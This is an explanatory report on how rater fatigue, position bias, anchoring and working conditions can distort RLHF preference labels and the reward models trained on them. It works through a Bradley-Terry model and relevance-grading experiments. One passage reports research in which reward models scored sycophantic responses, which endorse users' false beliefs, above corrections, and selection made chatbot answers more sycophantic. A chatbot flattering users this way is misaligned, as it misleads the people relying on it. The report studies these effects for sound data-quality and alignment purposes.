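# Fatigue, Order and Anchoring Effects in Long Preference-Labeling Sessions

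## What happens in a preference-labeling session

Companies that build chatbots train their language models partly on human judgments of quality. A rater reads a question or instruction (the prompt), reads two responses to it, and records which one is better. This record is a *preference label*. Some projects also ask the rater how much better the chosen response is. Raters make these judgments one after another, sometimes for hours, and a label may also depend on which response the rater read first, what she judged a minute earlier, and how long she has been working. There is little direct evidence of these effects in preference labeling, because researchers have measured them mostly in other kinds of repeated judgment, such as grading search results, annotating text and answering surveys made up of similar choices.

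### From two responses to a reward model

Developers use preference labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) outlines its three stages. A developer first fine-tunes a language model on example prompts with good answers. Raters then compare outputs, and the developer uses their choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives each response a single score. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Because this last stage uses the reward model's scores in place of raters' judgments, any pattern the reward model learned from the raters' choices can pass into the finished chatbot.

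*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how raters from the labeling company Scale AI labeled a public dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. Each rater received a prompt, two responses, and guidelines with examples. She first gave each response *absolute ratings*, which are scores on a fixed scale without a direct comparison, for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. She then compared the two. She could mark either response as slightly better, better or much better, or choose a seventh option for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless. The form had no option for a tie, because the team wanted to discourage neutral answers and make raters look for small differences. The rater also wrote down a reason for her choice.

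The team asked for three to five raters per pair and coded their choices from −3 (response 1 much better) to 3 (response 2 much better). For each pair, it kept the three labels closest to one another and rounded their mean. It discarded the pair if those three labels spanned more than two points. For example, if four raters answered −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the team would discard the pair. It also discarded pairs with a rounded mean of zero, which left 7,118. The team then trained reward models on these pairs, some with the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that raters prefer one response to the other. Bradley-Terry training widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses.

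A filter like this removes pairs on which raters disagree, but it doesn't catch errors that raters share. If three raters see the responses in the same order and all slightly favor the one they read last, they agree, and the filter keeps their label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk similarly argue that strain at work may shift raters under the same conditions in the same direction, which agreement checks would miss. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but report no measurements of raters.

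### From the first pair to the hundredth

The time needed to label a hundred pairs depends heavily on what raters have to do for each pair. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), a study of choices between pieces of program code, reports a pilot in which raters needed about an hour for 90 pairs, or 40 seconds a pair. For a version in which raters also explained their choices, the estimate was 6 pairs an hour. At these rates, a hundred pairs would take a little over an hour without explanations and nearly 17 hours with them, which is too long for one sitting. A *session* is an unbroken run of judgments by one rater, and studies differ in how long a pause must last to count as a break.

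A rater on the quicker kind of task has to read one response before the other, even in the first pair. The first response may set her idea of what an answer should look like, or the second may be fresher in her mind when she decides. If she tends to choose a response because it comes first or second, or because it is on the left or the right, she has a *position bias*. She can have this bias on her first judgment, when she is fully rested and has not yet judged any other pairs.

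From the second pair on, the items a labeler has already seen and the answers she has already given can influence her judgments. Any such influence is called a *sequence effect*. In a simple case, she chooses response 1 four times in a row and may then feel that response 2 is due. She may also check the citations in pair 21 because she caught an invented one in pair 20, although she checked none in pair 19.

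*Anchoring* is a sequence effect in which an earlier item or score serves as the reference point for later ones. Later judgments can move away from the earlier one, which is called *contrast*, or towards it, which is called *assimilation*. Suppose pair 11 set an excellent answer against a useless one, and the gap in pair 12 is moderate. That gap may look small after pair 11, so a rater showing contrast marks "slightly better" where she would otherwise have marked "better". Another rater, showing assimilation, has just marked "much better", stays near that end of the scale and marks it again. If a project employs both raters, the average over its labels may show no effect even though many individual labels are shifted.

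A rater's reference point can come from earlier in the session than the previous pair. She learns what "much better" means on this project from the first ten or twenty pairs, and if the queue opened with easy cases, she may carry a demanding standard through the rest of the day. An anchor can also come from within a single task. In the form that Wang and colleagues used, the rater scored both responses before comparing them, and she may well want her choice to match her scores. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how to assess the quality of legal work, raters alternated across tasks between evaluating against a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and making direct comparisons.

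By pair 80 our rater may be tired. She skims the second half of long answers, stops checking the arithmetic, and chooses by easier cues such as length, tidy formatting or the side of the screen. *Fatigue* means a decline in attention or effort with time on task. Researchers mostly infer it from behavior rather than measuring it directly. One sign is a fall in *discrimination*, the degree to which a rater's answers depend on real differences in quality. The effect on the labels depends on what replaces careful reading. Random lapses make the labels noisier, whereas habitually choosing the longer answer biases them toward length.

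A rater can also become more lenient. She might mark down an unsupported claim at pair 5 but let a similar one pass at pair 95. *Leniency drift* is a change over a session towards more favorable scores, or fewer flagged faults, for items of equal quality. Tiredness is one possible cause, and getting used to the model's faults is another. A forced choice between two responses reveals little of this drift, because she must pick one however lenient she has become. The drift would show in the scores she gives each response separately, and in how readily she declares both invalid.

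Position bias concerns which side of a pair a response appears on, while sequence effects and fatigue concern where the pair falls in the queue. Randomizing the sides therefore doesn't remove sequence effects, and a project that shuffles the queue for every rater could still show the newer model's answer on the right each time. The effects can also combine, as when a rater at the end of a long day stops reading after the first response and so develops a position bias she did not have in the morning. A lean towards one side can have causes other than position bias. Wang and colleagues found a slight lean towards the second response in their data, and suggested that raters may have favored what they read last or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

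### Practice looks like tiredness

Raters usually speed up during a session. They may be cutting corners because they are tired or bored, or they may have learned the task. A rater who checks the guidelines for the meaning of "verbose" at the first pair no longer needs to by the fiftieth. She has also learned where the model tends to go wrong and looks there first. Fatigue and learning can both reduce the time spent per pair, so the speedup alone cannot distinguish between them.

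Measuring quality as well as time can help distinguish learning from fatigue. Learning is the better explanation if a rater gets faster while staying as accurate and consistent as before, and fatigue is the better explanation if she also starts missing differences she used to catch. Project managers can check this with *gold items*, which have answers fixed in advance, or *hidden repeats*, which show a rater the same item again without telling her. Steady accuracy is still ambiguous, because learning may be raising it as fast as fatigue lowers it. Averages over many raters can also mislead. People who tire early tend to stop early, so the late pairs come disproportionately from raters with more stamina, and the average can hide fatigue in individual raters.

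New instructions can also make raters relearn the task in the middle of a project. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes a case from December 2024. Contract workers who evaluated Google's chatbot had been free to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, but new instructions reportedly told them to rate the parts they understood instead. (Google replied that such ratings do not directly affect its algorithms.) A shift in labels after such a change may be unrelated to fatigue.

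### Hours, pay and time limits

The most detailed recent survey is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union of Google-related workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. The sample covers many kinds of data work besides preference labeling, and recruiting through social media and worker networks probably drew in people with complaints. The median respondent earned $15 an hour and was paid for 29 hours a week.

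Advertised rates are often far higher. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI, says its average is $105 an hour, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, and offers $50 to generalists who review and annotate AI output. Pay varies even more across countries. According to figures from the Yale researcher Julián Posada, reported in Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), Scale AI's Outlier platform offers up to $180 an hour to doctors in the United States who evaluate AI responses, and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines.

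The form of pay may affect label quality as much as the amount. Paying by the item rewards speed from the first pair, and a rater who is rushing can look much like one who is tired. A worker in Time's *Side Hustle or Scam*, from 2024, said that one platform paid by the task or by the hour, depending on the project. Research teams seem to prefer hourly pay. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* set a rate of about €14 to €15 an hour, and the labeling company Snorkel AI typically paid the lawyers it recruited for *JudgmentBench* $100 to $150 an hour.

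A time limit can turn an hourly rate into a piece rate. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69 percent of respondents had to meet an average estimated time per task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker said that if he took ten minutes over a task with a five-minute allowance, he earned five minutes' pay. A former Outlier worker described projects with a five-minute average for reading and grading essay-length text, and others on which a task expired after an hour and the worker earned nothing. A contractor in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* saw a client cut the time per task and withhold pay for overruns. In 2023, Bloomberg had already reported deadlines as short as three minutes for checking an answer, as quoted in OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked*. These are individual accounts, but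 they fit the survey, and they mean that a rater may be working fast because of a time limit rather than fatigue or practice.

Much less is public about how long people work without stopping. One respondent to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey worked eight hours a day from home, and another did fact-checking all day in five-minute tasks. But two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks to appear, so time at the desk overstates time spent judging. Some people also start work tired. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a school social worker who logs on to Mercor after a full day's work, and a hospital doctor who adds about 10 hours to a week of 50 to 60. Neither account is specifically about preference labeling, but both show why counting minutes since login can miss much of a rater's fatigue.

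*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that crowd workers on Prolific preferred sessions of under an hour on average, while those on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Toloka preferred about two hours. These are stated preferences for studies that run over several sittings, so they are weak evidence of how long people actually work. Some research projects let raters choose, as *JudgmentBench* did by allowing them to spread the work over several periods. Others set a limit. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), an annotation study outside preference labeling, allowed six hours a day.

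Better records of labeling sessions must exist, since Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software so it can see when they work, as Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports. Outsiders mostly cannot see this information. Job postings typically do not name the AI developer, CBS News found, and the workers sign non-disclosure agreements. The datasets open to analysis often include timestamps, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, but they do not reliably include a code for the rater, and they usually lack time on task, breaks, workload and what the rater saw before. Someone who downloads such a dataset usually cannot tell how many labels the rater had already done that day.

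## How order and fatigue enter a preference label: a simple model

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the side of the screen, the rater's standards or how long she has been working. Adding these terms one at a time shows which effects distort a reward model and which drop out. The examples use invented values to keep the arithmetic easy.

### The formula and its assumptions

Let g be the score of response A minus the score of response B. The probability that a rater chooses A is then

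P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

This is the logistic function. With a gap of 0, 50 percent of raters choose A. With a gap of 0.8, 69 percent do, and with a gap of 2, 88 percent do. We can also calculate the gap from the share of raters who choose A. If 69 percent choose A, the odds are 0.69 to 0.31, and the gap is the natural logarithm of those odds (the log-odds), which is 0.8. Reward-model training does roughly this for thousands of pairs at once, adjusting the scores until their gaps match the recorded choices as well as possible. So anything that changes the share of raters who choose A also changes the fitted gap, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

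*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that a developer who uses this formula assumes that a single score captures everything that matters about a response, that preferences are transitive (a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), that labels are independent of one another, and that it makes no difference who gave them. The guide acknowledges that real data often violate these assumptions. For example, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that votes from Chatbot Arena, a public platform where people compare answers from two language models, depart from the rule of one score per model. Voters who care about different qualities could produce this pattern, but so could the similarity of the two models within a single vote, and the Arena data are not enough to separate these explanations.

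*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the more basic problem that a rater may record a choice without having any preference. In the formula, her gap is 0 and she chooses either response with equal probability, but a real rater might just choose the one on the left.

### Leniency cancels in a choice but not in a rating

Suppose a rater becomes more lenient during the afternoon and values every response L points higher than she did in the morning. Her choice depends on the gap, which is now

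(score of A + L) − (score of B + L) = score of A − score of B

L drops out, whatever its size, just as an added constant drops out when a developer fits a reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that preference data determine a reward model's scores only up to such a constant, because the fit depends only on differences between scores.

L still affects the label when the rater judges each response against a fixed standard. Suppose A is worth 0.5, B is worth −0.3, and she accepts anything above 0. In the morning, with L at 0, she accepts A and rejects B. Later, with L at 0.4, B rises to 0.1 and she accepts both, so on a form with a "both acceptable" option she may click that instead of choosing A. If she flags unsafe responses by a similar cut-off, she may also stop flagging B. Her absolute ratings of both responses rise by 0.4, so a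 developer who compared two versions of a chatbot by their average ratings would favor whichever version raters saw later in the day.

Leniency can still affect choice data, for example when a rater becomes tolerant of one particular fault, such as invented citations. If only B has that fault, the rater judges only B less harshly, and the gap between A and B narrows.

She may also change how often she declines to choose. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), participants play two browser games built by coding agents and vote for one of them, a tie, or "both bad". The Bradley-Terry fit treats a tie and a both-bad vote identically, as half a win for each side, so a voter who stops voting "both bad" changes the scores only if she picks winners instead of ties. Suppose she calls a third of pairs both bad, regardless of the gap, and chooses game A in 69 percent of the rest. A's share of wins is then 63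 percent, which corresponds to a gap of 0.52. If the games stay the same but she becomes so lenient that she never votes "both bad", A's share rises to 69 percent and the fitted gap to 0.80.

### What balancing the order achieves

A position term works like home advantage in sport. It adds a fixed amount p to the log-odds when A comes first and subtracts the same amount when A comes second:

log-odds of choosing A = g + p if A is first, g − p if A is second

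Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, use a form of this model for human judgments about where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's answer. They multiply the strength of the version in the first slot by a constant, which is the same as adding p on the logarithmic scale, and add a term for the tendency to declare a tie. The position term p can be negative, as it would be if position bias caused the slight lean towards the second response that Wang and colleagues found.

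If the true gap is 0.8 and the position term is 0.2, raters choose A with probability 0.73 when it comes first (log-odds of 1.0) and 0.65 when it comes second (log-odds of 0.6). If A always came first, the fitted gap would be 1.0, which is 25% too large. If each response comes first half the time, the average probability is 0.688, compared with 0.690 without position bias. The fitted gap is then about 0.79, so the error is negligible.

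Balancing doesn't quite restore the true value because it averages probabilities, and the logistic curve flattens towards its ends. When a rater already favors A, the bias can raise the probability of choosing A by less than it can lower it. This hardly matters when the bias is small, but with a position term of 1.0 the two probabilities are 0.86 and 0.45, their average is 0.654, and the fitted gap falls to 0.64. A stronger bias shrinks the better response's lead further but never reverses it. An analyst who knows which response came first can do better by estimating the position term along with the scores. This amounts to averaging the log-odds, 1.8 and −0.2, which gives the true gap of 0.8.

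### When raters discriminate less

A tired rater may still care about the same things but judge them less reliably. To represent this, the model multiplies the gap g by a discrimination factor k, so the log-odds of choosing A become k × g, plus or minus the position term. A rested rater has a k of 1. When k is 0, quality has no influence on the rater's choice.

*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives every annotator such a factor when ranking language models from comparisons. An annotator with a negative factor tends to choose the weaker model. Doubling all the models' scores and halving all the annotators' factors leaves every probability unchanged, so *am-ELO* requires the factors to sum to 1. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of clinicians' judgments on mental-health tasks, gives each annotator both an offset and a slope. These can separate someone who scores everything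 high from someone who barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

In these models an annotator has one factor for all her judgments. Bradley and Daly (1992), in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, had already let this factor change with the number of choices a person had made. They studied a travel survey in which people chose repeatedly between train services, and set the factor at 1 for the second choice because the first was clearly a warm-up. It fell to about 0.63 by the tenth choice and 0.24 from the fifteenth on. This result became a standard reference for survey fatigue, but it comes from a single dataset, as *Not Bored Yet* cautions, and survey design has changed since.

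The factor doesn't have to fall steadily, or at all. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows people who each labeled 200 images. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers picked these two people because their accuracy changed, so the examples are weak evidence of how common such changes are.

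A fall in discrimination shrinks the fitted gap between two responses. Suppose the true gap is again 0.8, there is no position bias, and raters give half the labels on a pair while rested, at a k of 1, and half while tired, at a k of 0.5. They choose A 69 percent of the time when rested and 60 percent when tired. The average is 64.4 percent, so the fitted gap is about 0.59 instead of 0.80, a loss of about a quarter even though no rater has become biased against A.

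If every gap shrinks in the same proportion, the ranking of responses stays the same. The ranking can change if raters are tired more often for some comparisons than for others. Suppose A beats a reference response by 0.8 and C beats it by 0.6. If raters compare C with the reference while rested and A with the reference when their discrimination has halved, the fitted leads are 0.6 for C and 0.4 for A, so the weaker response ranks higher. Bradley and Daly warned of a similar problem in travel surveys, where an analysis that gives noisy late choices as much weight as careful early ones can bias its estimates of what people value.

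Lower discrimination also makes position matter more. With a position term of 0.2, a response shown in the worse position needs a quality lead of 0.2 to make up for it when the rater is rested, and a lead of 0.4 when k is 0.5.

### When tired raters care about different things

A rater who stops checking facts may still notice clear headings and good grammar. A single discrimination factor cannot represent this, because it weakens her response to every quality equally. The model needs a separate weight for each quality:

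g = (weight on accuracy × lead in accuracy) + (weight on polish × lead in polish)

Let A be one unit better than B on accuracy and one unit worse on polish. A rested rater gives accuracy a weight of 1.0 and polish a weight of 0.6. When she is tired, her weight on accuracy falls to 0.3 and her weight on polish stays at 0.6.

| Rater | Weight on accuracy | Weight on polish | Gap in favor of A | Probability of choosing A |
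|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Tired | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.43 |

If half the labels come from tired raters, A wins 51 percent of the time and its fitted lead drops from 0.4 to 0.05. The lead disappears when tired raters supply about 57 percent of the labels, and above that share the reward model scores B, the less accurate response, higher. A fall in overall discrimination could not cause this reversal, because it can at most shrink A's lead to zero.

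Fatigue distorts labels most when one answer is more accurate and the other is more polished. If A were better on both, a rested rater would see a gap of 1.6 and a tired one a gap of 0.9, and both would usually choose A. A project's labels could therefore look sound on most pairs while its reward model learned the wrong trade-off between accuracy and polish from the pairs where the more polished answer is false.

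Bradley and Daly have some evidence that people weigh criteria differently at different stages of a task, and don't only become noisier. About 300 bus commuters in Stockholm ranked nine cards describing bus services by placing them along a metre stick between the best and worst possible options. They ranked the worst cards much less consistently than the best ones. Letting the amount of noise vary with rank improved the statistical model a great deal, and giving each rank its own weights on fares, travel time and so on improved it significantly again. The study doesn't show which criteria a tired rater would drop, because sorting nine cards is very different from an afternoon of labeling.

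### From a shifted label to a changed chatbot

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as the true value plus error. They attribute the error to the difficulty of the item, the rater's stable tendencies, and situational noise within one person, such as a mistake she makes when tired or distracted. Collecting more labels largely cancels out such mistakes if they go in all directions, but not if tiredness makes most raters favor polish.

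Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk build on this distinction, but they are concerned with psychological strain rather than ordinary tiredness. They suspect that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that immediately validate a person's feelings, especially when the prompt is about distress or loneliness. Their calculation applies to any shift in a consistent direction. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in the altered state, and that state changes the probability of choosing A by δ, the average probability changes by f × δ. For example, if 20 percent of the labels come from these raters and their probability of choosing A rises by 15 percentage points, the average rises by 3 points, such as from 0.50 to 0.53. Collecting a million labels under the same conditions would only give a more precise estimate of 0.53.

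When a preference probability rises from 0.50 to 0.53, a reward model that fits it exactly adds ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, to the reward gap between the responses. The same 3-point rise adds more when labelers already strongly prefer one response. For example, a rise from 0.90 to 0.93 adds about 0.39.

The developer then trains the chatbot on these scores, and for an idealized version of this training there is an exact formula. The extra 0.12 multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by

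e^(0.12 / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. At a λ of 1 the factor is 1.13, which few users would notice. At a λ of 0.1 it is about 3.3. A chatbot that would otherwise give the two responses equally often would then give A about 77 percent of the time. A weak penalty can thus turn a slight preference in the labels into a strong habit in the finished product.

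Under the same formula, a uniform loss of discrimination seems to be a milder problem than a wrong ranking. If every gap shrinks by a quarter, training behaves as if the penalty were a third stronger, and the developer can compensate by lowering the penalty. But if the reward model wrongly ranks a polished response above an accurate one, no choice of penalty will correct the order.

The model is a hypothesis with assumed values. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the 20 percent and the 15 points for illustration, and they say the size of the effect in real systems is unknown. Most public evidence of strain among data workers comes from content moderation and safety labeling. Real training also only approximates the ideal formula, and a chatbot chooses among a vast number of possible responses rather than two.

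The later links in the chain have better support than the first one. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to endorse a user's false belief. For each prompt containing such a belief, they had public reward models score 64 responses that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the endorsing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then had a language model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the selected one more likely to be sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less likely on the others. A tilt toward agreement in a reward model can therefore change what users see. The experiment did not test whether strain or fatigue among raters causes such a tilt.

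A developer might not notice the shift in routine testing. Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how well it predicts human labels held back from training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if the same raters supplied those labels under the same conditions, the labels contain the same shift, and a reward model scores better for having learned it.

### How 1,000 raters can be worth 48

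Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting prompts may also make similar judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey sampling, the Kish design effect, to show how much information such similarity costs. For clusters of n raters who each give one label, with a correlation of ρ between labels in the same cluster, the design effect is

D = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

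Dividing the number of raters by D gives the number of independent raters who would provide the same precision. In their example, 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, so D is 20.9 and the raters provide the same precision as about 48 independent raters. At a correlation of 0.2, that number falls to about 25. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference raters, so 0.1 and 0.2 are also assumptions.

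If everyone in a cluster always gave the same answer, asking 200 of them would reveal no more than asking one, so the five clusters would amount to five raters. With a correlation of 0.1, each additional person in a cluster still adds information, but less than the person before.

The expected shift is the same whether or not the labels are correlated, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. If 20 percent of labels shift by 15 points, the expected shift is 3 points. Correlation does change how far a single project may land from that figure. If strain affects whole sites at once, one project may have no affected sites among its five while another has two.

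This makes a real shift hard to detect. For a pair on which raters divide about evenly, 1,000 independent labels give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so a shift of 3 points would be barely detectable. With the precision of 48 raters, the standard error is 7.2 points, and the same shift would be indistinguishable from noise. Hiring more people at the same five sites would barely help, because at a correlation of 0.1 even an unlimited number of them would give the precision of only 50 independent raters. Adding sites would improve the precision, but it would reduce the shift itself only if conditions at the new sites were better.

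## Controlled experiments on what raters saw earlier

A researcher can measure a sequence effect directly by giving groups of raters different items at first and then having every group judge the same ones. Researchers have done this mainly with search results. A rater, called an assessor in this field, reads a query and a document and grades how well the document answers the query. No rater in these experiments chose between two responses from a language model. Much of the material comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running program for evaluating search systems. TREC's trained assessors have already graded the documents, so an experimenter can pick good or bad ones and arrange them in any order.

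### A run of poor documents lowers the bar

Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, had 82 people at a university grade documents one at a time, without being able to change earlier grades. The first 20 documents were of high quality for one group, medium for another and low for a third. Everyone then graded 28 more. People who had started with high-quality documents gave the later ones lower grades than people who had started with low-quality documents. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, put the net difference at around 0.3 points on a four-point scale. That is the gap there would be if one group graded 3 in 10 documents one full grade higher than the other group did.

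This is a contrast effect. An assessor who is new to a topic has no settled idea of what counts as relevant, so she forms one from the documents she sees. After twenty documents that barely mention the topic, one that answers half the question seems highly relevant. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), which looks for the same effect in language-model judges, describes the quality of the earlier documents as a threshold.

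The experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is in ordinary work. Raters started with twenty documents of the same quality in a row, which is unusual, and the 0.3 difference is between the two extreme groups. A rater with a mixed queue would presumably shift less.

A preference labeler who has just read twenty poor pairs would probably rate both responses in the next pair generously, so the effect is more likely to distort her absolute ratings than her choice between the two. Twenty pairs in which one response was far better than the other might also change how often she marks "much better", but Scholer and colleagues didn't test this, because their participants graded single documents and did not compare them.

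A lower bar would also explain a result from crowdsourcing. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016) paid 120 workers $4 each to mark 30 documents on one topic as relevant or not. Half the workers got 3 relevant documents and 27 irrelevant ones, and the other half got 15 of each. Within each half, some workers saw the relevant documents first, some saw them last, and some saw them mixed in with the irrelevant ones.

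In batches of 3 relevant and 27 irrelevant documents, order affected precision, the share of documents marked relevant that were actually relevant. Precision was highest when the relevant documents came first and lowest when they came last. Workers who saw the irrelevant documents first marked many of them as relevant and recognized few of the relevant ones at the end. In batches with equal numbers of each kind, order made no significant difference.

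The evidence is thin. The team ran six tests, covering three measures of quality in each of the two mixtures, so it required a p-value below 0.008. Only one result met that threshold, at 0.007. Accuracy and recall (the share of relevant documents that workers found) followed the same trend in the lopsided batches but did not reach significance. The study covered only one topic, and boredom may explain why workers missed some relevant documents at the end of a batch. Qarout and colleagues suggest starting with a few documents already known to be relevant, in effect as practice items.

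The nearest equivalent in preference labeling, which has no fixed class of "relevant" items, is a queue in which one model's response almost always wins. A labeler working through that queue might stop looking for exceptions, or could just as well start seeing exceptions that aren't there. This experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

Order may also affect how much raters agree with one another. *The Effect of Document Order and Topic Difficulty on Assessor Agreement* (Damessie, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) reports a pilot study that compared two document orders. Some assessors judged documents from most to least relevant, while others judged them in order of identification number, which mixes relevant and irrelevant documents. Agreement was higher among assessors who followed the identification numbers.

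This seems to conflict with the finding by Qarout and colleagues that workers did best when the relevant documents came first, but the two studies differed in both measure and design. Qarout and colleagues measured agreement with experts and showed workers three good documents followed by 27 bad ones. This study measured agreement among assessors as document quality declined steadily. The assessors may have agreed less because some relaxed their standards faster than others as quality fell.

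A pilot cannot settle this question. Damessie and colleagues published a second paper on order and agreement in 2018, and Sakai, Tao and Zeng (2021), in *WWW3E8*, released 259,000 relevance labels for studying the question. In a preference project that filters out pairs on which raters disagree, as Wang and colleagues' did, queue order could affect which pairs are kept, even if it didn't change the average choice.

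### A single document before the next one

Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, limited the earlier sequence to one item. They sampled 400 queries from training data for the Bing search engine and randomly picked two anchor documents and one target document for each. They hired 220 professional assessors in three groups. The 81 assessors in one group judged the targets without anchors. Those in the other two groups judged an anchor immediately before the target for the same query, for at most 20 queries each. Within each group, three assessors labeled each document Bad, Good or Perfect, and the team used the majority label.

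The three groups judged the same targets but labeled them differently. Compared with the group without anchors, raters were more likely to call a target Good after an anchor that assessors had called Good, and more likely to call it Perfect after a Perfect anchor. Both are assimilation effects. Raters were less likely to call a target Bad after a Bad anchor, which is a contrast effect.

The statistical evidence is strong only for Good anchors. A chi-squared test, which measures how much two distributions of labels differ, gave 80.49 for Good anchors, 8.91 for Bad and 6.76 for Perfect. Comparing three labels across two groups gives two degrees of freedom, as the paper states. But its p-values for Bad (0.0028) and Perfect (0.0093) match one degree of freedom. With two, they are about 0.012 and 0.034. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but a standard correction for running three tests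 would lower the threshold to about 0.017, and the result for Perfect anchors would no longer be significant.

A chi-squared value also grows with the number of labels, so it is a poor measure of effect size. The paper shows the shifts in bar charts but doesn't give the percentages in the text. Thomas and colleagues call the overall impact moderate.

Some assessors' general leniency could also explain the pull towards Good and Perfect. Shokouhi and colleagues sorted the anchors by the labels that assessors gave them, whereas Scholer and colleagues had fixed the quality of the opening documents in advance. A lenient assessor may call both the anchor and the target Perfect, even if the anchor had no influence on her. The group without anchors does not correct for this, because it contains lenient and strict assessors in the usual proportions. But strict assessors would then call both documents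 Bad, and Shokouhi and colleagues found the opposite. The contrast after Bad anchors is therefore harder to explain away than the assimilation, although the statistical evidence for it is weaker than for the effect of Good anchors.

Other evidence for assimilation has the same weakness. Carterette and Soboroff studied TREC assessors' records and found that marking one document relevant raised the chance of marking the next one relevant by a relative 22 percent, according to Thomas and colleagues. They had no comparison group without anchors, as Shokouhi and colleagues point out. Shokouhi's team also examined six weeks of Bing's search logs. When searchers left the first result they opened within 15 seconds, they also left the second within 15 seconds 46 percent more often than if the two visits were unrelated. Poor results tend to appear together, so the team also compared these visits with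 visits to the same pages by searchers who had opened nothing else first. The time spent still differed. But an impatient person hurries through both pages, and the team could not use the logs to separate impatience from the influence of the first page.

### Why grades move away in one experiment and closer in the other

Shokouhi and colleagues think both findings can be right. In their view, twenty poor documents change what an assessor expects of documents on the topic in general. One document is too little to do that, but it may lead her to expect that the next will be similar.

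Suppose the query is "how to get red wine out of a wool carpet", and an assessor reaches a page about cleaning wool carpets that deals only with coffee. On a scale from 0 to 3, assessors who have seen nothing else give it an average of 1.5, which is also the average for documents in general. Suppose also that two effects, with invented sizes, change this grade. A run of earlier documents moves it away from the run's average by a tenth of the difference between that average and 1.5. The document just before moves it towards that document's grade by a tenth of the difference between that grade and 1.5. The first effect adds 0.15 after a run of worthless documents and subtracts 0.15 after a run of excellent ones, a difference of 0.3, as in Scholer and colleagues' experiment.

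| Run of 20 documents | Document just before | Effect of the run | Effect of the document just before | Average grade for the carpet page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | Worthless | +0.15 | −0.15 | 1.5 |
| Worthless | Excellent | +0.15 | +0.15 | 1.8 |
| Excellent | Worthless | −0.15 | −0.15 | 1.2 |
| Excellent | Excellent | −0.15 | +0.15 | 1.5 |

Scholer and colleagues gave all three groups the same later documents, so what came just before each of these was much the same for everyone, and the groups differed only in the earlier run of documents. Shokouhi and colleagues' assessors judged one anchor and one target for a query and then moved on, so they never built up a long run on one topic. Each design isolates one of the two effects, and neither team studied them together. In real queues the two effects may often cancel. For example, a labeler whose poor items come in blocks would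 be in the first row of the table, and someone who checked her grades would see no sequence effect.

Run length cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, a single worthless page should lower the carpet page's grade to 1.35, but in Shokouhi and colleagues' data, assessors were less likely to label a document Bad after seeing a single Bad one.

The size of the difference between the documents may explain this better. Shokouhi and colleagues note that Good and Perfect documents are both relevant, and are more like each other than like Bad ones. After a page about car tires, the carpet page is plainly better, so the assessor contrasts the two and gives the carpet page a higher grade. After an excellent page about wine stains, the carpet page seems similar, so she gives it a similar grade. This account also fits the poor runs in Scholer and colleagues' experiment. Some psychologists add that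 people who notice an influence on their judgment try to correct for it and can overcorrect, and assessors would easily notice twenty bad documents in a row.

The account fits less well with the finding that runs of good documents *lowered* later grades. It could still hold if the drop came mainly from later documents that were obviously worse than the opening ones. Testing this would require sorting the targets by their own quality and checking whether assimilation appears only when target and anchor are close in quality. Shokouhi and colleagues' comparison pools all the targets that followed a given kind of anchor, so it cannot show this.

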